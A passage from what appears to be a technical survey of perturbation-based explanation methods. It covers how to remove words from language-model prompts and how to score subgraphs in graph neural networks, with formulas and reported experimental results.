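The smallest available unit is the token, but splitting a word into several tokens can distort its score. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) scored the tokens of short prompts. One prompt, about the launch of the Cassini space probe, contains a text labeled "Passage" and a question labeled "Question". The models split "Passage" into two tokens, which scored lower than the single token "Question". In another prompt, "Sentence" scored high in models that kept the word whole and lower in GPT-Neo, an older model that split it.

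This is probably because the model can infer one half of a word from the other. When only "age" is missing from "Passage", few other endings fit, so the model loses little information. Both halves can then score low even if the model relies on the word, much like the two identical groups in the molecule. Removing all of a word's tokens together fixes this, whereas adding the two scores does not.

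A long document has too many words to test one by one. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) therefore score whole sentences first, then split only a few of them, such as the highest-scoring ones, into phrases or words. If a system answers from several retrieved documents, scoring can start with whole documents or paragraphs.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score only whole sentences, arguing that a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. This makes the explanation easy to read, but a sentence's score can't show that the answer depended on a single "not" within it.

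Part of the input usually stays fixed. When Hase and colleagues explain an answer about a document, they never remove words from the question, because the question determines how the model should process the document. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest also keeping fixed wording such as "Context:". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that read both images and text, keeps the chat template, the standard markers that separate the turns of a conversation. It also keeps the model's generated reasoning, because that is what it aims to explain. However, in one of its two test settings, it removes question words along with parts of the image.

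Parts of a prompt that are left out of the scoring can still affect the answer. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced the label "Passage" with "Sentence" in the Cassini prompt, a small Llama model gave an answer that they judged more coherent, though both answers contained the right year. An explanation that scored only the passage would not have shown this effect.

### Five ways to remove one word

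*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses the example "It's a masterpiece." Suppose a classifier labels this sentence positive and we want to score "masterpiece". If "'s" counts as a word, "masterpiece" comes fourth and the full stop fifth.

**Deletion** closes the gap and leaves "It's a ." The full stop moves up to fourth place, the grammar breaks and the praise disappears. Harbecke and Alt describe a hypothetical classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would change the label, while deleting words from a negative review would not. The scores would reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar rather than the words that carry the sentiment. Deletion doesn't always break the grammar, though. *Interpretation of NLP models through input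 marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which still reads well without "great".

**The MASK token** is the placeholder used in BERT's original training. Putting it in the fourth position keeps every other word where it was and marks that a word is missing, so the sentence has a gap but keeps the rest of its grammatical structure. The token doesn't specify the missing word's meaning, although BERT can partly guess it from the context. Kim and colleagues reject this option because the token never appears when BERT is later trained as a classifier.

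**A zero embedding** replaces the numbers that represent "masterpiece" with zeros. The model still adds the information that this is the fourth position, so the other words don't move, but the grammar is undefined because no real word has this embedding. Kim and colleagues use the similar name "zero erasure" for a different method, which inserts token number zero in BERT's vocabulary, the padding token that normally fills up short texts to a common length. When they replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with this token, the predicted probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890, which made the comma look important.

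**Blocking attention** leaves "masterpiece" in the text but stops every other position from drawing on it. The remaining words keep their positions (first, second, third and fifth). Apart from this gap in the numbering, the grammar and meaning are the same as after deletion. Hase and colleagues rescale the remaining attention weights so they add up to 1 again. This gives the remaining words more weight, which makes the method closer to structural deletion in graphs than to message suppression.

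**Filling in** means replacing the removed word with words that a language model generates, such as "classic" or "failure", running the classifier on each version and averaging the results. The other words keep their positions if the new word has as many tokens as the old one. The text usually stays grammatical, but its meaning varies between versions.

### Averaging over likely replacements

Let $x_{-i}$ be the text without its word $i$, and let $v$ be a possible replacement. Filling in estimates the classifier's probability for label $y$ without the word as

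$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{v}p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v\mid x_{-i})\;p(y\mid x_{-i},v)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model's probability that $v$ stands in the gap. For example, suppose that "classic" has a probability of 0.7 and "failure" 0.3, and that the classifier's probability for "positive" is 0.96 with "classic" and 0.02 with "failure". The average is about 0.68. If the original sentence scored 0.98, "masterpiece" gets an attribution of 0.30.

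Harbecke and Alt published this method for text in April 2020, and Kim and colleagues published theirs, called input marginalization, six months later. Both build on image methods that average over plausible pixel values. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements per word from BERT and subtract the average probability from the original one, as in the example. Kim and colleagues sum over the vocabulary and compare log odds instead:

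$$a_i=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_{-i})}{1-p(y\mid x_{-i})}$$

Log odds keep changing even when a probability is already close to 1, so they avoid the saturation that hid toxic groups in the molecules. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, most of which would never fit the gap left by the removed word. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only candidates with a probability above 0.00001 and rescale the sum over those that remain.

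In the comma example, replacing the comma with "not" would cut the predicted probability to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001. Across 500 explanations of film-review labels, words that annotators marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with filling in and 0.175 with the padding token.

This apparent improvement is mainly evidence of plausibility, because a classifier may really react to a comma. Kim and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 700 sentences, in which filling in scored an area of 0.497, against 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token (lower is better). But the test replaced the top-ranked words with samples from BERT, which is nearly the same operation that filling in uses, and the experiments on graphs gave good reason to distrust a result when the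 test and the method match in this way.

Deletion and filling in also measure different things. Deletion measures whether the other words are enough for the label, whereas filling in measures how much the label depends on this word rather than another likely one. Harbecke and Alt explained why a classifier labelled the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deleting "forced" made little difference. Replacing it with "cold" or "old" left the probability of "negative" at 1, but "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful" reduced it to below 0.001, so filling in gave "forced" a high score.

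The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, 0.52 on film reviews, and only 0.25 on a task about whether sentences are grammatical. The low correlation on the last task isn't surprising, since deleting a word often creates the kind of error the classifier is meant to detect.

Filling in works poorly for predictable words. If the language model assigns almost all the probability to the original word, it mostly puts that word back, so the score is close to zero however much the classifier relies on the word. Harbecke and Alt add that the replacements may be grammatical but make no sense for the task, and that language models sometimes make grammatical errors.

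Removing several words at once makes the calculation harder. For two gaps, Kim and colleagues multiply the probability of the first replacement by the probability of the second given the first. Each additional gap increases the number of combinations and leaves BERT with less context for predicting replacements. Kim and colleagues therefore stopped their deletion test at 20 percent of the words.

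### How removal affects accuracy

Hase and colleagues compared all five operations on ordinarily trained models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with a revised training procedure, with ten random seeds each on two datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every operation removed the same tokens, so the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model.

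Blocking attention and replacing words with the MASK token affected accuracy least. The better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than MASK for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Kim and colleagues' concern about MASK therefore seems to matter less than they expected, presumably because the models retain what they learned about the token in their original training.

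Filling in regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best operation, which is odd for a method intended to produce natural text. One explanation is that it can change the correct label. If BERT turns "It's a masterpiece" into "It's a failure", a classifier that correctly labels the new sentence negative is marked wrong, because accuracy is still measured against the original positive label. In SNLI, changing one noun can likewise turn an implication into a contradiction. Lower accuracy after filling in therefore doesn't have to mean that the text was more unusual for the model.

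Averaging should reduce this problem, because replacements that push the prediction in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the prediction depends more on the remaining words. Hase and colleagues averaged over only 10 samples, but they had tried up to 100 and found 10 slightly better, so too few samples probably weren't the cause. Heavy removal is a more likely cause, because when 80 percent of a short review is missing, BERT has to generate most of the text.

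The experiment is therefore a good argument against filling in many words at once, but a weaker one against replacing a single word. The ranking of the other four operations is more reliable because none of them adds new evidence. Filling in also took more than ten times as long. For ordinarily trained models, Hase and colleagues recommend MASK or blocking attention, though they would prefer to train the model on altered texts.

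### Models without a MASK token

Hase and colleagues experimented with masked language models. Autoregressive models usually lack a MASK token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with a diffusion language model, which learns to treat MASK as missing information because it learns to predict masked tokens at every position. For an autoregressive model, zero embeddings and padding tokens are out of distribution.

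Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removing words from a film review puts it out of distribution for a language model. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model. They had trained one further on film reviews and left the other, a general instruction-following model, unchanged. They removed the words that each of three attribution methods ranked highest, and counted the resulting review as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99 percent of the original sentences.

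| Removal operation | Trained on reviews | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocking attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The threshold would put about 1 percent of unaltered sentences out of distribution, so the figures for the first version are unremarkable. For the instruction-following version, no operation reliably kept sentences in distribution, including the two that worked best for BERT. Erasing did best with two of the three methods for choosing words. These results show that advice based on BERT may not apply to a chatbot, but they don't show how often the answers became unreliable, because a model can still classify an unlikely sentence correctly.

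Researchers have not settled on what should replace a removed word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zero and average embeddings because they can be out of distribution, and instead uses a mask token designated for each large language model. The Gemma results suggest this may not solve the problem. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, which occurs in ordinary text, but extra spaces in the middle of a sentence may look like the layout of a table. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces words with padding tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to as much as 20 percent of the context, which leaves token positions and tokenization unchanged.

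Shilpika and colleagues avoid placeholders by adapting filling in to autoregressive models. Such a model predicts a token only from the words before the gap, so they use Bayes' rule to take account of the words after it. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the response and $p_{i\to v}$ the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v B(v)\,P(r\mid p_{i\to v})},\qquad B(v)\propto P(v\mid p_{<i})\,P(p_{>i}\mid p_{<i},v)$$

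The weight $B(v)$ is large if $v$ is likely after the earlier tokens and the later tokens are likely after $v$. A positive score means the actual token made the response more likely than the average alternative would have. The method needs no second language model, and the replacements are likely according to the model under study.

The method requires a lot of computation because the sum runs over the entire vocabulary, and the model has to reprocess the rest of the prompt and the response for each candidate. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The method has the same weakness with predictable words, and most of the near-zero scores in their tests were for tokens that the context almost determines.

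### Models behind an interface

Many commercial models are available only through a text interface, so users can't change embeddings or block attention, and often can't see probabilities. They can still delete words, replace them with a visible placeholder, or have another language model write a replacement. A row of underscores works as a placeholder only if the model doesn't treat it as a blank to fill in.

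Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that word-removal experiments are unreliable for large language models. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may refuse to respond to unnatural text. It may also answer from what it learned in training, and it may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed.

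Some of these objections to perturbation are stronger than others. If an answer stays the same when its supposed evidence is removed, that is a useful finding about the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. Random variation and sensitivity to wording are more serious problems, because a single run can't separate them from the effect of the missing word.

*Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of a targeted edit with that of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes a similar share of the tokens. If removing a sentence changes the answer no more than rewording the prompt does, there is little reason to give that sentence a high score. A paraphrase is only one possible baseline, but using one is better than assuming that rewording would not change the output.

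Rezaee and colleagues train a stand-in for the target model on the target's prompts and responses to judge which sentences belong together. They then train a small network to pick out the prompt sentences that explain a chosen part of the response. Explaining a new response requires no further calls to the target. But masked prompts can be out of distribution for the stand-in too, so they can periodically send such prompts to the target and retrain the stand-in on the target's responses. The result describes patterns in the target's past outputs, and Rezaee and colleagues don't claim that it establishes causes.

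### Measuring a change in generated text

If probabilities are available, one way to measure a change in generated text is to keep the original answer fixed and see how likely it remains. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log probability over the $\ell$ tokens of the original answer $y$, given an altered input $x$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens of the original answer, which can hide the effect of removing text. Suppose the answer is "Paris, the capital of France". Removing the source passage may make "Paris" unlikely, but the remaining words are easy to predict after "Paris", so the average falls only a little. The average can also fall merely because the model would now give the same answer in different words.

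The other option is to let the model answer again and measure how similar the new text is to the old one. This works through any interface and tolerates changes in wording, but it can miss a small change that matters, such as "launched in 1997" becoming "launched in 1979". The new answer may also differ just because the model generated it a second time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared log probabilities, a fixed-answer measure, with several similarity measures. On news summaries from a small model, log probabilities gave a clearly different ranking of the input units from the similarity measures. Explanations based on log probabilities also did well in the deletion test with each of the three measures used in it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore recommend these explanations when probabilities are available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's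 embeddings of their tokens.

In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more of them thought that the BERTScore explanations captured how the model had produced its summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that the survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed, which may differ from how faithful they were.

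## Finding the subgraph that explains a prediction

A graph with 30 edges has about a billion subsets of edges. At a thousand model runs per second, testing them all would take 12 days for a single prediction. To explain the label of one node, a method can skip edges too far away for their messages to reach it, but the remaining edges often still have too many subsets to test. Explanation methods therefore approximate, either by replacing the yes-or-no choice about each edge with an adjustable weight or by testing a limited number of subsets.

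They also look for different things. In the molecule with two identical toxic groups, a method looking for sufficient evidence can stop at group A, while one looking for a change that flips the label has to find both A and B.

### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the label $Y$:

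$$\max_{G_S}\ H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the network is certain of one label. The term $H(Y)$ is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find a subgraph that, as the only input, makes the network as certain as possible. This is a form of the retention test. As *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out, the objective captures sufficiency. It does not measure what happens when the subgraph is removed.

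Low entropy alone doesn't guarantee the right label, because a subgraph that makes the network certain of "harmless" also has low entropy. In practice, Ying and colleagues minimise a loss that specifies the label $y$. With their two main penalties written out, it is

$$\min_M\ -\log P(y\mid A\odot\sigma(M))+\lambda_1\sum_{e}w_e+\lambda_2\sum_e h(w_e)$$

where $A$ is the table of edges, $M$ holds one learned number per edge and $\sigma$ converts that number into a weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1. The first penalty keeps the explanation small. The second uses the entropy of each weight, $h(w)=-w\log w-(1-w)\log(1-w)$, which is highest at 0.5, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1.

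The procedure follows steps that *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes as common to this family of methods. It starts with an initial mask, adjusts the mask by gradient descent and keeps the $k$ edges with the highest weights. Ying and colleagues set $k$ to 10 for molecules.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. To avoid the problem with zeros that affects the charge of a neutral atom, Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values $Z$ sampled from the data:

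$$X=Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F$$

A feature with $F=1$ keeps its real value $X_S$, and one with $F=0$ gets the sampled value.

In principle, the weights in the soft edge mask are probabilities of keeping each edge, and the method should average the loss over many random subgraphs. Instead, it runs the network once on the average graph, in which every edge is present at partial strength. The mathematical justification for this shortcut assumes that the loss is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of neural networks, but report that the search often finds good explanations.

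*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) analyses the simple case where a node's score is a sum of contributions from its neighbours. It proves that, without the shortcut and the penalties, the best subgraph contains exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. If three edges contribute 3, 0.01 and −2, the objective keeps the first two, so it discards evidence against the label and, without a size penalty, keeps even trivial evidence for it. One gradient calculation would find the same edges, so a lengthy search is worthwhile only when the network combines its evidence in a more complex way.

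When the network labels a whole graph, the edges GNNExplainer selects may not be connected. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest connected piece when the explanation should be a single group, as in chemistry. If a molecule has two toxic groups far apart, this step discards one. Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's results can change from one restart to the next.

### What thresholding does to a soft mask

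Suppose a node adds up four messages of 1 each, and the network predicts "toxic" if the sum is at least 2. A mask that gives every edge a weight of 0.5 produces a sum of 2, so the prediction is still "toxic". This mask has the same size penalty as one that keeps two edges and drops the other two.

To get a subgraph from this mask, we have to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 removes all four edges and changes the label, while 0.4 keeps all four and so doesn't show which edges matter. The search tested a graph with four half-strength edges, not either of these graphs. The entropy penalty discourages such a mask, but it is weighed against the other terms, so some weights may still end far from both 0 and 1.

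A low weight on an edge also doesn't mean that the network has lost the information the edge carries. If a layer divides the weighted sum of its messages by the sum of the weights, giving every edge a weight of 0.1 produces the same result as giving every edge a weight of 1. In other networks, later layers can amplify a message that the mask has scaled down.

The weights can even create evidence. Four half-strength messages add up to the same value as two full ones, so the next layer responds as though the node had two neighbours, even though there may be no such node in the original graph. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) call this the "introduce evidence" problem of soft masks in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*.

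Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how often thresholding changes the prediction. On BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with small house-shaped patterns attached to it, 19 percent of GNNExplainer's final subgraphs led to a different label from the original. For nodes at the top of a house, with a cut-off of six, the figure was 66 percent. They recommend running the network on the final subgraph, which takes one extra run per candidate, and moving to the next-best explanation if the label has changed.

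### Training one explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer has to start a new search for every prediction. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) instead train a small network, PGExplainer, to predict the mask. For each edge, it takes the final states of the edge's two nodes and outputs a number $\omega_{ij}$. To explain a node's label, it also takes that node's state, because the same edge may matter for one node but not another.

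During training, PGExplainer turns each number into a random weight:

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, each edge is either kept or removed, and the probability of keeping it is $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$, which is about 0.88 when $\omega_{ij}=2$. A higher temperature produces intermediate weights, which gives training a usable gradient. Luo and colleagues run the graph network on several masked versions of each graph, compare the outputs with the original prediction and adjust the explainer to reduce the difference across all graphs.

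Once PGExplainer is trained, it explains a new graph in one pass over the edges, while GNNExplainer needs a pass for each step of its search. Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times, not counting training time. PGExplainer needs the network's internal node states, so it can't explain a model that is available only through its outputs.

Sharing one explainer also changes what it can express. If the two toxic groups have identical surroundings, their atoms have identical final states, so PGExplainer must give both groups the same scores, while GNNExplainer could pick one arbitrarily. PGExplainer also treats the edges as independent, so it can't represent "keep either group, but not both". If it kept each whole group with a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the samples would contain neither.

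Luo and colleagues show a mutagenic molecule for which GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and part of a nitro group, while PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups. They prefer PGExplainer's answer because carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. But the network may still use the rings. Wu and colleagues' toxicity model predicted "non-toxic" for some molecules after the ring attached to a toxic group was removed. If the mutagenicity network also needs both the rings and the nitro groups, GNNExplainer's answer is more faithful in that it includes the rings.

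PGExplainer's nearly discrete weights should reduce the leakage that affects soft masks, but it still chooses the top edges in a separate step afterwards. In Himmelhuber and colleagues' experiment, 18 percent of its final subgraphs changed the label, almost the same share as for GNNExplainer.

GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in 2021, also trains a shared explainer, but it makes a separate decision about each message in each layer. An edge may carry essential information in the first layer and nothing useful in the second. For the message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $l$, GraphMask substitutes

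$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(l)}=z_{uv}^{(l)}\,m_{uv}^{(l)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(l)}\big)\,b^{(l)}$$

where the gate $z$ decides whether to keep the message and $b^{(l)}$ is a replacement vector learned for that layer. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The result is a list of the messages that the prediction needs, layer by layer.

The edges stay in the graph, so this is a variant of message suppression with a learned vector in place of zero. The learned vector avoids assuming that a zero message means "no information". All graphs share the vector, so it can't carry information about a particular graph, but it could still favour a common label. If most of the training molecules are toxic, a vector that pushes the output towards "toxic" would let more gates close without revealing what the network used.

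### Searching with whole nodes

SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues' method, keeps or removes whole nodes and considers only connected subgraphs. It arranges these subgraphs in a tree that starts with the full graph, and each branch removes a node. A Monte Carlo tree search follows branches that have scored well but occasionally tries less-explored ones, until the remaining subgraph is small enough.

To score a candidate, SubgraphX treats it as a single member of a Shapley game in which the nearby nodes outside it are the other members. It draws $T$ random sets $S_t$ of those other nodes and averages the effect of adding the candidate:

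$$\phi(G_S)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(S_t\cup G_S)-u(S_t)\big]$$

A subgraph can score well because it contributes to the prediction in combination with other parts of the graph, even if it isn't enough by itself. Each part of the graph is either selected or left out, so there is no soft mask to threshold.

The method requires many model runs. Scoring 1,000 candidates with 100 random sets each would take 200,000 runs for one prediction. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, describe the method as impractically slow for larger or denser graphs. The subgraph must also be connected, which is a problem if the two toxic groups are at opposite ends of a molecule. A small explanation can then contain only one of them, and one that contains both must include the irrelevant atoms between them.

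SubgraphX sets the features of unselected nodes to zero. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) shows how that can make a bad explanation look good. In its example, each of four nodes has one number as its feature, and the model outputs 1 if the numbers add up to at least 0. Replacing all four numbers with zeros gives a sum of 0, so the output is still 1, and an empty explanation passes the retention test. If one of the replacement values is −1 rather than 0, the output changes.

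Their method, Zorro, selects nodes and features outright and fills in the rest with random values. The score of a selection $S$ is the probability that the prediction survives:

$$F(S)=P_Z\big[\Phi(X_S,Z_{\text{rest}})=\Phi(X)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the predicted label, $X_S$ the selected values and $Z_{\text{rest}}$ the random ones. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Zorro therefore builds the selection greedily, adding one node or feature at a time.

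Funke and colleagues also define an explanation's stability as $1/(1+\mathrm{Var})$, where the variance measures how much the result changes between random fillings. Each filling either preserves the label or doesn't, so the variance is at most 0.25 and stability lies between 0.8 and 1. An explanation that never preserves the label has a stability of 1, so Zorro instead optimises $F(S)$, which is high only if most fillings preserve the label.

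A greedy search can miss two parts that only work together, because adding either one alone brings no improvement. Zorro also leaves the edges in place, so it can identify important nodes and features but not important edges. It takes a lot of computation because it estimates each score from many random fillings, and these may be unlike anything in the training data.

Zorro found several separate explanations for the same prediction, each sufficient on its own. Funke and colleagues conclude that the networks use duplicated information in different parts of the graph. The molecule with two identical groups is a small example of this duplication, which a method that returns only one subgraph would miss.

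### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to change to get a different prediction. If only deletions are allowed, the task is to find the smallest set of edges $U$ for which

$$\Phi(G\setminus U)\neq\Phi(G)$$

CF-GNNExplainer explains a node's label by removing different sets of edges, recording those that change the label, and returning the smallest. In the two-group molecule, an equivalent search over groups would have to remove both groups to change the label.

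A counterfactual explanation can be incomplete because breaking a pattern usually requires fewer edges than building it. Tan and colleagues give the example of a molecule that is mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. A counterfactual explanation might name only three of the edges in this structure, since removing them is enough to break it. A search for sufficient evidence may instead return the whole structure along with unnecessary edges from other rings.

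CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction, so the edges it names don't have to sustain the original prediction by themselves. This matters when interpreting Himmelhuber and colleagues' finding that 39 percent of its final subgraphs changed the label, twice the rate for GNNExplainer.

Tan and colleagues combine the two requirements in a method called CF². Leaving out node features, it looks for the smallest edge mask $M$ that meets both of these conditions:

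$$\Phi(A\odot M)=\Phi(A),\qquad \Phi(A-A\odot M)\neq\Phi(A)$$

The selected edges must preserve the label when kept alone and change it when removed. For the nitrobenzene molecule, these conditions favour the complete structure without the extra rings. For the two identical groups, the smallest set of edges that meets both conditions is A and B together.

To make the search practical, Tan and colleagues replace the count of selected edges with a sum of weights, so CF² also uses a soft mask. But the two conditions rule out one of the failures described above. If every edge has a weight of 0.5, then $A\odot M$ and $A-A\odot M$ are the same graph, so the model can't give them different labels, as the conditions require.

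All of these methods explain a prediction using parts of the graph that are present, but sometimes the evidence is that something is missing. For example, a network may predict "harmless" because a molecule contains no toxic group. Deleting atoms or bonds usually does not create such a group, so there may be no deletion that changes the label.

### Missing edges as evidence

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) illustrates this with a network of known drug interactions. A model predicts that drugs A and B are safe to take together. Adding an interaction between A and a third drug, C, changes the prediction to a higher risk of a hypersensitivity reaction. A subgraph of the original network could not include this interaction, because it contains only interactions that are in the network. If the patient already takes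 C and nobody has tested whether it interacts with A, the explanation gives a doctor a specific interaction to investigate.

Allowing edges to be added makes the search much larger. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has 276 pairs of atoms, so there are 251 places to add an edge but only 25 edges to delete. Many of the additions would also be chemically impossible. One method, C2Explainer, therefore allows only additions from a list fixed in advance.

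Villia and colleagues compared CF², which only deletes edges, with several methods that can also add them. D4Explainer generates altered graphs with a diffusion model, RSGG-CE uses a generator paired with a second network trained to recognise its output, and GIST uses a technique from image style transfer. They also ran an exhaustive search over combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. The table gives the share of graphs whose label each method changed and, in brackets, the average number of edits.

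| Method | Edits allowed | BA-2Motifs | BBBP | Twitter | Graph-SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | deletions | 79% (5.1) | 22% (2.1) | 1% (1.6) | 6% (2.2) |
| D4Explainer | both | 88% (36.7) | 90% (10.5) | 82% (8.2) | 86% (9.0) |
| RSGG-CE | both | 96% (8.5) | 34% (4.7) | 38% (7.9) | 45% (8.7) |
| GIST | both | 57% (29.6) | 38% (28.0) | 79% (32.4) | 80% (25.7) |
| Exhaustive search | both | 100% (1.0) | 65% (1.6) | 44% (1.4) | 54% (1.4) |

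BA-2Motifs is synthetic. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can cross the blood-brain barrier, and the other two datasets contain sentences converted into graphs of words and labelled by sentiment.

On the three real datasets, CF² found far fewer changes than the methods that can add edges. Villia and colleagues conclude that going beyond deletion is crucial, especially for classifying whole graphs. The results are consistent with that but don't isolate the effect of adding edges, because the methods also differ in how they search and how many edits they make. On BBBP, D4Explainer used about five times as many edits as CF². Running the exhaustive search with deletions only, and again with both deletions and additions, would have been a cleaner test.

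Adding edges may matter more for labels that depend on the whole graph than for node labels, because a node's label depends on a small neighbourhood that a few deletions can disrupt. CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, changed the label of every tested node on three of four datasets, using an average of 1.1 to 2.7 deletions. On the fourth, Tree-Cycles, it succeeded for only 39 percent of nodes, while D4Explainer succeeded for all of them.

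D4Explainer has a high success rate but is much slower than RSGG-CE. It took about 31 hours to train on Graph-SST5, compared with about 14 seconds for RSGG-CE, and then about 7 seconds per graph, compared with 0.13. The exhaustive search ran out of time on some of the larger real graphs, so its percentages there are lower bounds on what a few edits can achieve. On BA-2Motifs, however, it always found a single edit that changed the label, so most of the 36.7 edits that D4Explainer averaged there were unnecessary.

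### Parts that matter only together

A subgraph shows which parts matter but not how they work together. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that is important only if another path exists to complete a cycle. The network needs both, and separate scores for the two can't express that. Shapley interactions extend the Shapley value to measure such effects. For two units $i$ and $j$ among $d$, one common version is

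$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\big[u(S\cup\{i,j\})-u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S\cup\{j\})+u(S)\big]$$

The bracket compares the effect of adding both units with the sum of their separate effects. For the two identical toxic groups, it equals $1-1-1+0=-1$, indicating that they are substitutes. For a nitro group and a ring that are toxic only in combination, it equals $1-0-0+0=1$. Each part has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, so only the interaction distinguishes the two cases.

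Computing interactions by brute force requires running the model on every subset of nodes. GraphSHAP-IQ, a 2025 method by Muschalik and colleagues, avoids this with the same shortcut it uses for exact Shapley values. With linear pooling and a linear output layer, the network's output is a sum of contributions from each node, so nodes can interact only if they all fall within some node's neighbourhood. The method therefore needs only the subsets of each neighbourhood. For 30 atoms with neighbourhoods of 10 atoms each, that is at most 30,720 model runs instead of about a billion.

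Jena and colleagues describe the limits of this approach. The amount of computation grows almost linearly with the size of the graph if the graph is sparse and the network is shallow. In deep networks or dense graphs, the neighbourhoods become too large, and the user has to cap the number of nodes per interaction, which makes the result approximate. If the output layer isn't linear, distant nodes can interact and the shortcut no longer works.

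The interaction between two groups also depends on whether the output is a logit or a probability. In the earlier example, the logit for "toxic" was −3 with neither group, 3 with either one alone and 9 with both. The interaction is $9-3-3-3=0$, because each group adds 6 regardless of the other. On the probability scale, it is about −0.86. The groups may therefore appear to be substitutes only because the logits were converted to probabilities.

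Jena and colleagues propose using a quantum computer to calculate exact Shapley values faster. Their algorithm first runs the graph network on every non-empty subset of nodes, and the quantum step speeds up only the calculations after that, so the number of model runs still doubles with each additional node.

Another option is to group edges first and remove each group as a whole. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SeeExplainer. For a graph of $n$ nodes, SeeExplainer chooses the $\sqrt n$ nodes with the most neighbours as centres and assigns the other nodes to them. It then keeps splitting a group in two as long as the edge-to-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the group being split.

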